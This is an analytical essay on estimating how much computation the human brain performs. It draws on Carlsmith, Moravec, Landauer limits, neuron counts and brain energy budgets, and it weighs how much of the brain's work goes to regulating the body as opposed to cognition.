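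Scaling up from the retina gives estimates of the brain's computation that differ by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on how the two are compared. The table shows the results of applying the ratios that Carlsmith collected to two figures for the retina, Moravec's and the one from the salamander network.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Whole brain, from 1e9 per second | Whole brain, from 1e13 per second |
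|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 |
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 |

Moravec recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled from the retina to the brain by number of neurons and got 1e13. He later preferred mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain have different structures and constraints, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams, which changes an estimate based on mass by a factor of 20.

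### Image classifiers, speech and translation

Image classifiers can be compared with the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, uses 1e9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need 1e10 FLOP/s to match that speed.

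To scale this up to the whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess what fraction of the brain does the same work. He put the visual cortex at 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons and, for a middle estimate, assumed that 1 percent of the visual cortex's capacity goes to classifying images. He also assumed that this takes 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 uses, because people recognise more categories and cope better with unfamiliar pictures. That gives 1e12 FLOP/s for 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain, or 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for all of it. With other guesses, the result ranged from 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

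There may be no correct fraction, or even a meaningful lower bound such as a millionth. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" The visual cortex also helps people to judge distances, predict movement and decide how to act on what they see. Even its earliest stage, V1, responds to more than what the eyes see. In mice, the animal's own movements predict activity there. Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded 307 neurons in the V1 of monkeys and found that the image explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing in only about half of them.

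The estimate also depends on the choice of task. EfficientDet-D7, a network that also finds where each object is in a picture, uses about 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2. Basing the estimate on EfficientDet-D7 instead could raise it by two orders of magnitude.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made similar comparisons with other tasks. The speech-recognition system Deep Speech 2 needed about 1e9 FLOP/s to transcribe speech in real time. If the equivalent work takes at least 0.1 percent of the brain's capacity, the whole brain needs no more than 1e12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system needed about 1e11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence every second. If that work takes 1 percent of the brain's capacity, the total is 1e13 FLOP/s. Drexler concluded that his reference machine, which performs 1e15 FLOP/s, probably has at least ten times the brain's capacity.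 That would put the brain at 1e14 FLOP/s or below.

Drexler's fractions are judgements, and his estimate is inversely proportional to them. If translation took 0.01 percent of the brain instead of 1 percent, the estimate would rise from 1e13 to 1e15. The systems he compares with people also match them only on a narrow version of each task. A person who translates a sentence usually understands it well enough to answer questions about it, and this understanding may require most of the computation.

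### Whether the sampled part is typical

All these calculations assume that the rest of the brain needs about as much computation, for its size or activity, as the part with a machine equivalent. There are reasons to doubt this even for the parts that think. The retina has fewer connections per neuron than the cortex and fewer loops that feed signals back to earlier stages, and it probably changes less with experience. But Moravec argued that the retina had evolved to do more computation for its size than average nervous tissue, because vision is so important to survival. Drexler also presumed that typical brain tissue is less active than a working retina.

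The assumption fails most clearly for the circuits that run the body. Scaling by volume assigns about 7e10 instructions per second to every cubic centimetre of the brain, including the tissue that paces breathing. But the retina processes a million points of light ten times a second, while a breathing circuit maintains perhaps 15 breaths a minute and adjusts them to slow signals such as blood carbon dioxide levels. Heart pacemakers and similar devices already take over some of the body's regulation with far less computing power than a supercomputer.

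This method therefore can't measure how much of the brain's computation goes to bodily regulation. If regulatory tissue makes up 5 percent of the brain's volume, scaling by volume will assign it 5 percent of the computation, no matter how much it actually performs.

Machine equivalents could show how much computation an AI needs for cognitive tasks alone, without counting any for bodily functions such as breathing. This would require knowing how much computation a machine needs for each cognitive task, and the existing comparisons cover too few tasks.

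### The energy needed to erase a bit

Physics can set an upper limit on the brain's computation even if we don't know how the brain works. Some physical limits are too high to help. Lloyd (2000) calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5e50 operations a second, but its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Landauer's principle gives a more useful limit because it applies to a machine that runs at an ordinary temperature on a known amount of power.

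The principle sets the least energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. That makes the computer's memory more orderly, and by the second law of thermodynamics the surroundings must become more disorderly to compensate. The minimum energy is

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. The brain runs at about 310 kelvin, and its surroundings for this purpose are the blood and skull, which are about as warm. Each erasure therefore takes at least 3e-21 joules. A brain that uses 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, can erase at most about 7e21 bits per second.

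In 2016, Sandberg published a limit more than twice as high, 1.6e22 erasures per second. He also started from 20 watts and body temperature, but gave the minimum energy per erasure as 1.3e-21 joules. He probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693), since that substitution gives 1.29e-21 joules and 1.6e22 erasures per second, which match his figures. Landauer's formula requires the natural logarithm, so the correct limit is 7e21 erasures per second.

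The limit also assumes that all 20 watts go to computation. One rough estimate is that 40 percent of the brain's energy goes to work other than signalling, much of it cellular upkeep. Subtracting that share leaves 12 watts, enough for about 4e21 erasures a second. Those 12 watts still include bodily regulation, because neurons that control the heart use signalling energy like any others.

#### Why an erasure is not a FLOP

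Ordinary computers erase bits whenever they do arithmetic. Adding two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so unless the computer saves one of the inputs, it loses at least 8 bits. If each addition erased only 8 bits, an ideal machine running on the brain's power could do about 9e20 additions a second. Practical circuits also erase bits at intermediate steps. Hänninen and colleagues (2011) found that the most efficient design they compared erases 512 bits in an 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the limit to about 1e19 operations a second.

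But the brain may not do arithmetic this way, and in principle a computation can be very long without erasing anything. For example, only one pair of primes gives any particular product, so recovering the primes from their product, which is called factoring, loses no information. Landauer's principle therefore sets no minimum energy for factoring, even though factoring a large number takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. A brain that worked in a similar way could do more than one FLOP's worth of computation for each bit it erased.

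Several physicists told Carlsmith that this was unlikely. Jess Riedel pointed out that the brain has to discard most of what the senses take in. When a rock flies towards someone's head, trillions of photons reach the eyes, but the person only has to decide whether to dodge left or right. Jared Kaplan expected computing systems in general to erase about one bit per operation, because they rarely do much with a bit before discarding it.

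The brain's energy use also gives evidence of a limit on its computation. A typical spike in the cortex releases more than 1e10 times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Computers that avoid erasure would have to waste almost no energy at any step, and the brain's warm, noisy and fairly large components seem poorly suited to that. Christiano estimated that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, which supplies cells with energy, for useful computation equivalent to one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2e20 ATP molecules a second, so his estimate implies a limit of 2e19 FLOP/s. Michael Frank, who works on computers designed to avoid erasure, was less sure and thought some of the brain's processes might come close to wasting no energy.

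Carlsmith concluded that matching the brain is very unlikely to need more than 7e21 FLOP/s. He relied mainly on these arguments about the brain's hardware, which make little use of Landauer's principle. The limit would still rule out most of the estimates for simulating molecules, but it is 7 million times his central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, too high to test whether that figure is about right.

### Whether the brain is close to its limits

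Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the practical limit, even though a spike uses 1e10 times Landauer's theoretical minimum. His reason is that the minimum leaves out most of what a real computer has to do, such as sending signals from place to place. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of tiny segments, each of which needs enough energy to pass on a bit reliably. Sending one bit a millimetre then takes about 1e-13 joules, more than 30 million times the minimum for erasing it. He calculates that at an average of 10 bits per second, the brain's wiring needs at least 1 watt, or perhaps 0.1 watt if the signals can be less reliable.

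Cannell makes a similar calculation for synapses, which he thinks perform something like a multiplication with up to 8 bits of precision. A synapse represents a value by the number of charged particles that cross a membrane, and random variation limits the precision. He estimates that 8 bits require about 100,000 particles, which puts the minimum power for all the brain's synapses between 0.1 and 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual power use at about 10 watts.

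If Cannell is right, AI as capable as a person would arrive only when conventional chips are near their physical limits, leaving little room for better hardware to make it far more capable soon afterwards. He also expects such an AI to resemble a brain, since the brain would already be close to an efficient design.

But efficient hardware can run an inefficient algorithm. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, and a computer could replace them all with one FLOP, however little energy each spike wasted. Cannell says his essay doesn't directly address software efficiency. His wiring estimate also takes the brain's layout as given, and he leaves open whether a different layout could do the same job with less wire. His argument therefore puts a lower limit on the energy a machine would need to do everything the brain does, including regulating the body, but it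 doesn't determine how much of that work an AI has to do.

### Signal traffic

Moving data can take more energy than calculating with it. *Brain Efficiency* gives the example of a graphics chip running a neural network as large as the brain. The connection strengths would fill about 1e15 bits of memory. Fetching them from memory chips 3 centimetres away would take about 3,000 joules each time, and doing so 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain stores those strengths in the synapses, so it has to send only the neurons' signals over long distances.

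If communication is such a large part of the brain's work, the amount of communication might also indicate how much the brain computes. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI, made an estimate using traversed edges per second, a measure of how quickly a supercomputer can follow the links in a large network. It counted each spike through a synapse as following one link, which gave the brain roughly 2e13 to 6e14 links per second. The supercomputers in its comparison followed about 2e9 links per second for every 1e12 FLOP/s of computing power. A brain with the same ratio would have 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

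The main weakness of AI Impacts' estimate is its assumption that brains and supercomputers strike the same balance between arithmetic and moving data. The supercomputer ratio amounts to 500 FLOP for every spike through a synapse, five times the most that Carlsmith allowed for transmitting one. The ratio may be that high only because engineers find it easier to add arithmetic to a chip than to move data around it. The number of spikes also comes from the same rough figures for synapses and firing rates as the estimates from neurons, so AI Impacts' result is not independent evidence for them.

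Measuring traffic in bytes per second gives a much lower estimate. Christiano estimated that the brain sends at most about 1e9 bytes a second over long distances and 1e11 over short ones. A V100 GPU moves about 9e11 bytes a second between its processor and memory while performing up to 1e14 FLOP/s. If the brain did as much computation per byte of short-distance traffic, it would perform about 1e13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought estimates of this kind might prove informative, but he had not checked them.

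#### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, 2025) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A fast typist, for example, presses about ten keys a second, and each letter of English adds only about one bit because the preceding letters make it fairly predictable. The senses take in far more, around 1e9 bits per second.

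A low output rate doesn't show that a machine could match this output with very little computation. A computer that spent a year finding the two prime factors of a 250-digit number would output about 830 bits, an average of less than 0.0001 bits per second, however many FLOPs it did each second. Choosing the next word in a proof might similarly take a great deal of thought, which the typing rate doesn't measure.

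The same caution applies to the circuits that run the body. A command to speed up the heart carries very little information, but the brain may still have done a lot of work to produce it. A machine that did the same job with a known amount of computation would be better evidence. Zheng and Meister's figure isn't evidence either way, because it measures what people choose to do and leaves out the signals that control their organs.

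The three main calculations give the following results.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine equivalents | Retina at 1e9 instructions per second × 1e5 for the brain's size | 1e14 instructions per second | The retina may not be typical of the brain |
| Physical limits | 20 watts ÷ 3e-21 joules per erasure | At most 7e21 bit erasures per second | Erasures do not convert directly into FLOP |
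| Signal traffic | 2e13 to 6e14 links per second × 500 FLOP per link | 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s | Brains may not share the balance of supercomputers |

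## Brain circuits that regulate the body

None of the whole-brain calculations separates out the computation that runs the body. Anatomy can partly make up for this, because biologists have located many of the regulating circuits and counted the neurons in the large regions that contain them. The circuits with the best-known functions take up very little tissue, but neuroscientists disagree about whether a large part of the cortex also regulates the body.

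### How the brain steadies blood pressure

The reflex that restores blood pressure when a person stands up starts in the aorta, just above the heart, and in the carotid arteries of the neck. Nerve endings in the artery walls have ion channels that open when the wall stretches, so the nerve endings produce more spikes when pressure is high and fewer when it is low.

The spikes travel along two nerves to the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, where they reach a group of neurons called the nucleus of the solitary tract. From there the signal takes two routes. One leads to neurons whose axons run through the vagus nerve to the heart, where they slow the cells that set its rhythm. The other inhibits the neurons in the medulla that drive the sympathetic nerves, which speed up the heart and narrow the blood vessels.

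When blood pressure drops, the vagus nerve stops slowing the heart, often within a beat or two. The sympathetic nerves, no longer inhibited, become more active and narrow the blood vessels over the next several seconds. As the pressure recovers, the artery walls stretch again, their sensors fire faster and both responses fade.

A program could do the basic job by comparing each pressure reading with a target and adjusting the heart rate in proportion to the difference. With one reading per heartbeat and perhaps 20 arithmetic steps per reading, it would need about 20 FLOP/s. But pressure has to rise during exercise, and a reflex with a fixed target would counteract the increase. In the living reflex, signals from higher in the brain shift the target, so even this simple loop depends on regions that do other work.

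### Breathing, temperature, hunger and hormones

The medulla also paces breathing. In rats and mice, the rhythm comes from a few thousand neurons called the pre-Bötzinger complex, which send bursts of spikes towards the muscles that draw in air. When carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, acidity rises, and nearby neurons respond by making breathing faster and deeper.

Most of the other regulating circuits meet in the hypothalamus, which lies at the base of the brain just above the pituitary gland. The human hypothalamus weighs about 4 grams, roughly 0.3 percent of the brain. Neurons at its front combine temperature signals from the skin with their own response to the temperature of the blood. They trigger sweating and send more blood to the skin when the body is too hot, and trigger shivering when it is too cold.

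Other neurons in the hypothalamus drive eating, and a mouse has about 10,000 of the best-studied type. Leptin, a hormone from fat cells, makes these neurons less active when the body has plenty of stored energy. A separate cluster of about 20,000 neurons in a mouse keeps the daily rhythm of sleep and waking. The hypothalamus also controls hormones. When the blood becomes too salty, for example, some of its neurons release vasopressin through the pituitary gland, which makes the kidneys retain water.

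The three rodent counts add up to about 35,000 neurons. Even if people had a thousand times as many, the total would be 35 million, or 0.04 percent of the neurons in a human brain. This is too low for all of bodily regulation because it covers only the cells at the centre of three circuits. Their inputs and outputs are left out, so setting an upper limit requires counting whole regions.

### A ceiling from neuron counts

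*Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009) is the source of the count of 86 billion neurons that most brain estimates now use. Textbooks had long given 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glia, but nobody had directly counted either in a whole human brain.

Neurons are hard to count under a microscope because their density varies from place to place. Azevedo and colleagues avoided this problem by grinding up brain tissue in detergent, which destroyed the cells but left their nuclei intact. They used the brains of four Brazilian men who had died between the ages of 50 and 71 without cognitive impairment, and separated each brain into large regions before grinding it. Shaking the liquid spread the nuclei evenly, so a small sample was representative of the whole. One dye marked every nucleus, and a second stain marked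 the nuclei of most types of neuron. The process took four to six weeks per brain.

The four brains had an average of 86.1 billion neurons and 84.6 billion other cells. The neurons were spread very unevenly.

| Region | Neurons | Share of neurons | Mass | Share of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 69.03 billion | 80% | 154 g | 10% |
| Cerebral cortex and the white matter beneath it | 16.34 billion | 19% | 1,233 g | 82% |
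| Everything else measured | 0.69 billion | 0.8% | 118 g | 8% |

The last row includes the hypothalamus and most of the brainstem. If everything in that row only regulated the body, subtracting its share of the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s would leave 9.9e14 if compute is divided by neuron count, or 9.2e14 if it is divided by mass. The cerebellum may also help with regulation, but people born without one can survive, so the vital circuits must be elsewhere.

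Most of the tissue in the last row has other jobs. The basal ganglia help select movements, the thalamus passes sensory signals to the cortex, and part of the midbrain steers the eyes. Large bundles of fibres connect one region to another. The hypothalamus makes up only about 3 percent of the 118 grams.

Azevedo and colleagues left out the medulla, which contains the main circuits for blood pressure and breathing, because the autopsies had cut through its lower end at different levels. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) cites an older estimate of fewer than 1 billion neurons for the brainstem. Adding a full billion to the last row raises it to 1.7 billion, or about 2 percent of the brain's neurons. This correction is generous because it counts the upper brainstem twice. Including the medulla would make little difference to the share of mass, since even an extra 10 grams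 would raise it only to 8.4 percent.

The neuron stain also misses some types of neuron, including some in the brainstem. If every cell in the last row were a neuron that the stain had missed, the row would hold 8.4 billion neurons, about 9 percent of the total. Azevedo and colleagues considered this extreme case but thought it very improbable, because so much of the tissue consists of fibres and their supporting cells.

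The whole-brain total is uncertain too. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that existing studies support only a range of 61 to 99 billion neurons. The 0.69 billion neurons in the last row would be 0.7 to 1.1 percent of that total.

The upper limit on regulation's share of computation is less certain than the limit on its share of neurons, because neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum may have more synapses than average and may fire more often. If each of these 0.69 billion neurons had 10,000 synapses, they would have 6.9e12 in total, or 0.7 to 7 percent of the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. If a tenth of these 6.9e12 synapses belonged to regulating circuits and received spikes ten times as often as synapses elsewhere, regulation would account for up to about 6.5 percent of all spikes through synapses. Much higher firing rates could raise the share further.

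### Devices that take over regulation

Implanted medical devices provide some evidence that regulating the body can take little computation. Some have used versions of the 6502, a simple processor. At 1 megahertz, such a chip carries out fewer than a million instructions a second, less than a billionth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. A pacemaker's battery typically lasts about ten years, which limits the whole device to a few tens of microwatts, around a millionth of the power the brain uses.

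But a pacemaker takes over very little of the brain's work. The heart generates its own beat and keeps doing so after a transplant, when surgeons have cut its nerves. The brain only speeds the beat up or slows it down. Some pacemakers imitate this by using a motion sensor to raise the rate when the wearer starts walking. They don't respond to a fall in blood pressure as the reflex does, and they don't narrow the blood vessels or anticipate a frightening event.

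Closed-loop insulin pumps also replace a function performed mostly outside the brain. In a healthy person, cells in the pancreas detect glucose and release insulin largely by themselves, while the brain adjusts how they respond. With a pump, a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, and a program predicts how the level will change and adjusts the insulin dose. Even if the program did a million arithmetic steps for each reading, it would average only about 3,300 a second. Many users also have to tell the pump when they are about to eat, so their brains still do some of the predicting.

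A mechanical ventilator comes closer to replacing a brain circuit. It can set the rhythm of breathing for a patient whose medulla no longer does so, and it can run on an ordinary embedded processor. Hospital staff still choose many settings and adjust them as the patient's blood gases change, although some machines automate part of this. The ventilator also can't time breaths around speech or swallowing the way a healthy brainstem does.

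These machines suggest that a program can maintain a rhythm or hold a level steady with almost no computation compared with estimates for the brain. They don't show how much computation the brain's own circuits perform, or how much it would take to coordinate them all at once in a person who is running, digesting lunch and fighting an infection.

### The case for including much of the cortex

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, and her colleagues think a brain's core task is allostasis, or regulating the body by anticipating its needs. In their view, remembering where food is, paying attention to a threat and deciding whether to run all serve this task. They also argue that the cortex takes part in regulation directly. They therefore think it is a mistake to look for regulation only in small circuits at the base of the brain.

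In *Evidence for a large-scale brain system supporting allostasis and interoception in humans*, Kleckner, Zhang and colleagues (2017) began with anatomical studies of macaques. Researchers had injected the animals with tracers, substances that travel along axons and reveal which regions connect. Two parts of the cortex stood out: the cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner face of each hemisphere, and the insula, a patch hidden beneath the folds at the side. Areas at the front of both send axons straight to the cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem that control the organs. The middle and back of the insula receive sensory signals from inside the body.

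Kleckner and colleagues then looked for the same connections in people, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen. Blood oxygen usually rises where neurons have become more active. They analysed scans of 280 people lying at rest, and measured where in the brain the fMRI signal rose and fell in step with the signal at eight starting points in the insula, cingulate cortex and amygdala. They repeated the analysis with another 270 people. Five of the connections that the animal studies predicted, or 8 percent, did not appear.

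The connected regions formed two well-known, overlapping networks, the default mode network and the salience network. The default mode network is more active when people are doing no set task, and researchers associate it with memory and with thinking about other people. The salience network responds to events that demand attention. Both contain many of the hubs through which distant parts of the cortex communicate, which Kleckner and colleagues took as a sign that regulating the body is central to how the brain works.

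In a behavioural test, a third group of 41 people rated how aroused they felt while looking at 90 emotionally powerful photographs, and electrodes measured their sweating through skin conductance. The ratings followed the skin measurements more closely in people with a stronger connection between the back of the insula and the middle of the cingulate cortex. This links that connection to awareness of the body, but the experiment didn't test whether either network controls an organ.

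#### The 7-tesla scans

Small brainstem structures are hard to see in an ordinary research scanner, which has a magnetic field of 3 teslas. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cortical and subcortical mapping of the human allostatic–interoceptive system*, used a 7-tesla scanner that could distinguish points 1.1 millimetres apart. They scanned 90 people for 30 minutes each and compared activity in 7 places in the cortex and 14 below it, including a cluster in the medulla that contains the nucleus of the solitary tract. The scans matched more than 96 percent of the connections known from animal studies.

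That match is less impressive than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues found dense connections among almost all the regions they examined. A method that finds links nearly everywhere will also find most of the real ones. For instance, they reported links between parts of the cingulate cortex and a relay station for vision, although animal studies show almost no direct connection between them. Such links can be real but indirect. A parietal region used as a control, with no known role in regulating organs, also showed consistent links to four of the regions below the cortex, including the cluster in the medulla.

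Some of the missing links seem necessary for regulation. For example, the scans didn't show the known connection between the hypothalamus and the medulla cluster, perhaps because signals from such small structures are noisy. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't compare the strength of the network's connections with bodily signals, such as the brain's electrical response to each heartbeat.

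#### Whether a connection shows a function

In *Is "Allostasis" The Brain's Essential Function?*, the pseudonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic objected to inferring these networks' purpose from their connections. Some regions in the networks do regulate the body, but that doesn't make regulation the function of the whole network. Every part of the brain connects to every other part by some route, so the same reasoning could show that the entire brain exists to move the left thumb. Neuroskeptic also asked why the overlap should make the salience network part of an allostasis network rather than the reverse.

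Kleckner and Barrett replied that these networks always contribute to regulation while they do other things, since the heart, hormones and immune system never stop working. They said they had never claimed that regulation was the networks' only function, or even their main one.

This answers the objection, but it also weakens any argument from their work that maintenance takes a large share of the brain's computation. If regulation need not be the main function of these networks, we can't infer much from their size about how much of their computation it uses. The claim about the brain's core task doesn't settle the amount either, because brains could have evolved to keep bodies alive and still use most of their computation to find food and avoid predators, which require perception, memory and planning.

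### Activity that follows the body

Heart activity at rest correlates with slow changes in both the default mode and salience networks, according to *Allostasis as a core feature of hierarchical gradients in the human brain*, and tasks that challenge the control of the heart and blood vessels activate both networks. *Widespread Autonomic Physiological Coupling Across the Brain-Body Axis* reports that in several independent groups of people, the average fMRI signal across the whole brain rose together with heart rate, breathing volume and the tension of blood vessels. Deep breaths and changes in arousal during sleep produced the same sequence of changes.

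An fMRI scan detects blood oxygen, which the body can change without any change in what neurons are doing. If half the cortex brightens on a scan whenever the heart speeds up, that doesn't show that half the cortex is controlling the heart. *Sympathetic activity contributes to the fMRI signal* explains that breathing alters the amount of carbon dioxide in the blood, and carbon dioxide widens the brain's vessels. fMRI signals also track bodily signals more closely as people become less alert, which *Functional MRI signals exhibit stronger covariation with peripheral autonomic measures* links partly to such effects on blood flow.

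Blood flow is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the first set of recordings, the brain's electrical activity also rose with the heart rate, and scalp electrodes measure that activity without relying on blood oxygen. *Beyond noise to function* accepts that breathing and heart activity can account for much of the whole-brain signal, but argues that the signal is not only noise from outside the neurons. The correlation could still have a common cause. For example, a sudden sound wakes up the cortex and speeds up the heart, even if neither regulates the other.

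Recordings from mice avoid the problem with blood flow because they measure neurons more directly. Researchers recorded more than 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice while tracking the animals' running speed, pupils and whiskers. *Scale-free behavioral dynamics directly linked with scale-free cortical dynamics*, a later analysis of these data from seven mice, reports a direct link between patterns of movement and neural activity. *Brain-wide presynaptic networks of functionally distinct cortical neurons* describes recordings from a part of the mouse cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers. The mice were in darkness and had no task, yet a simple program could work out their running speed and whisker movements from the neural activity.

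Similar signals appear across the mouse brain, and they continue while the animal looks at pictures or makes decisions. This is strong evidence that much of the activity in the cortex carries information about the body. However, most of that information concerns running, sniffing and whisking, which belong to sensorimotor control. Pupil size is the main exception, because it also reflects arousal. The mouse recordings therefore provide little evidence that the brain spends a large share of its computation on regulating heartbeat, temperature or hormones.

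It's also unclear how the brain uses this information, according to *Facemap*, which predicts neural activity from videos of mouse faces. The visual cortex might use running speed to tell whether the scene is moving or the mouse is. In that case, the signal is an input to vision, and its presence doesn't show that the visual cortex regulates the body. To show that a region regulates the body, researchers would have to disable it and see whether regulation gets worse.

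### How much the share could rise

The table shows how the regulatory total changes with the amount of cortex counted as regulatory. The insula takes up roughly 2 to 3 percent of the cortex's surface, and the anterior cingulate, the front part of the cingulate cortex, takes up about 1 to 2 percent. The middle of their combined range is 4 percent. No comparable figure is available for the default mode and salience networks as Kleckner and colleagues mapped them, so the table uses a third of the cortex as an illustration. It adds each portion to the 0.69 billion neurons and 118 grams outside the cortex and cerebellum, assuming that neurons and mass are spread evenly over the cortex.

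| Cortex counted as regulatory | Share of brain's neurons | Share of brain's mass | Left from 1e15 FLOP/s, by mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 8% | 9.2e14 |
| Insula and anterior cingulate (4%) | 1.6% | 11% | 8.9e14 |
| A third | 7% | 35% | 6.5e14 |
| All | 20% | 90% | 1e14 |

Adding the insula and anterior cingulate barely changes the estimate. Assigning a third of the cortex to running the body lowers it by less than a fifth of an order of magnitude. To lower it by a full order of magnitude, a forecaster would have to assign the entire cortex to that, which would leave little besides the cerebellum for language, mathematics and everything else people want from AI.

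The larger shares also overstate how much computation an AI could omit. If Barrett and her colleagues are right that the same neurons support memory and regulate the body at the same time, an AI without a body would still need the computation that supports memory. The more the brain combines the two jobs, the less a forecaster can subtract for either one.

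## What the brain spends its energy on

The regions that contain the best-known regulating circuits hold roughly 1 to 2 percent of the brain's neurons. Reports on the brain's energy use can make the share spent on running the body seem much larger. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) reports that a brain working on a demanding task uses only 5 percent more energy than a brain at rest, and that most of the brain's function goes to maintenance. The 5 percent is a difference in fuel use between two states of a working brain and doesn't measure computation in either of them. It therefore doesn't show that 95 percent of the brain's computation is maintenance, which would leave only 5e13 of Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s for everything else.

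### Where the 5 percent comes from

The article drew on *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier research. Many of the human studies it covers used positron emission tomography (PET). Researchers inject volunteers with a radioactive molecule that resembles glucose, the brain's main fuel. Cells take up the molecule and start to break it down but can't finish, so it collects most where cells use the most glucose, and a scanner detects its radiation. The scan doesn't show whether a cell used its glucose to send signals or to repair itself.

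Jamadar and colleagues took the 5 percent figure from *The restless brain*, a 2010 paper in which the neurologist Marcus Raichle summarised earlier work. Raichle describes the additional energy use during tasks as "often less than 5%" of the baseline. Jamadar and colleagues give it as about 5 percent, and Quanta assigns the remaining 95 percent to the brain's "base metabolic load". The figure is therefore a rough summary of how small the changes usually are, rather than the result of a single experiment.

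In the 1950s, Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues found that mental arithmetic did not measurably change the whole brain's oxygen use. The brain consumes a large, steady amount of energy regardless of the task, which Raichle later called its "dark energy".

Energy use can change by a much larger percentage in a single region than in the brain as a whole. Lennie (2003) reports in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* that glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50 percent when people go from darkness or closed eyes to watching a rich, flickering pattern. If the visual cortex accounted for 4 percent of the brain's glucose use, this would add 2 percent to the total. Parts of the default mode network become less active during many tasks, which offsets some of the rise.

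Measurements of glucose use can also overstate changes in energy use. Cells get about 30 molecules of ATP from each molecule of glucose by breaking it down completely with oxygen, but only 2 if they stop after the first stage. Jamadar and colleagues note that glucose use rises more than oxygen use when neurons become more active. In the extreme case where cells stop after the first stage for all the additional glucose, 50 percent more glucose would supply about 3 percent more ATP.

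The baseline in these comparisons includes a lot of thinking. A person lying in a scanner with nothing to do might plan dinner or remember last week. A task such as studying a bus timetable replaces those thoughts with others, so the 5 percent measures only how much more energy the brain uses on the task than on idle thought.

### Three meanings of maintenance in one claim

Jamadar and colleagues attribute most of the brain's energy use to keeping neurons in working order and to activity not tied to an immediate task, such as consolidating memories. Quanta adds the regulation of temperature, blood sugar and heart rate. Of these three uses, only bodily regulation is computation that an AI could clearly omit, and neither source gives a separate figure for it.

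Jordan Theriault, a neuroscientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta that the brain's energy is "mostly spent on managing your body", along with navigating a complicated environment. He speculated that most of the background energy goes to predicting what will happen next, so that the brain can allocate the body's resources in advance. This resembles Lisa Feldman Barrett's view. Here too, an AI might still need much of the computation, because predicting a storm takes the same understanding of weather whether the purpose is to keep warm or to write a forecast.

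The location of the brain's energy use doesn't show whether that energy supports cognition or regulation of the body. Jamadar and colleagues report that networks involved in attention, working memory and decisions use more energy at rest than networks for sensing and movement. In some of these regions, signalling takes up to 67 percent more energy than in sensorimotor regions. This suggests that the background energy supports cognition. However, the regions that use the most energy include parts of the cingulate cortex, which Kleckner and colleagues assigned to their network for regulating the body, and researchers disagree about what that network does.

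### What a spike costs

Neuroscientists have estimated how brain cells use energy by calculating how much each process in a neuron needs. A neuron at rest keeps most sodium outside its membrane and most potassium inside. Spikes and synaptic signals let sodium in, and a pump in the membrane pushes it out again, using one molecule of ATP for every three sodium ions. Neuroscientists can therefore calculate the energy a process uses from the amount of sodium it lets in.

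In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), Attwell and Laughlin estimated how signalling energy is divided in rodent grey matter, which contains most of the brain's cell bodies and synapses. Assuming that neurons fire four times a second on average, they attributed 47 percent of this energy to spikes and 34 percent to the currents that incoming signals set off in the receiving cells. They attributed another 13 percent to maintaining the resting potential, the voltage across the membrane of a cell that isn't firing, and the remaining 6 percent to releasing and recycling chemical transmitters.

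Their figure for spikes was too high because it relied on data from squid. The size of the membrane and the change in voltage determine the least sodium that can produce a spike. In the squid's giant axon, potassium flows out while sodium is still flowing in, so the cell has to let in about four times the minimum. Later recordings showed that mammalian neurons waste much less sodium. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) replaced the factor of 4 with 1.24 for the cortex.

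If the original total is 100 units, this correction reduces the 47 units for spikes to about 15 and the total to about 68. The 34 units for receiving cells haven't changed, but they now make up half the total. Howarth and colleagues published shares of 50 percent for receiving cells, 21 percent for spikes, 20 percent for resting potentials, and 9 percent for releasing and recycling transmitters.

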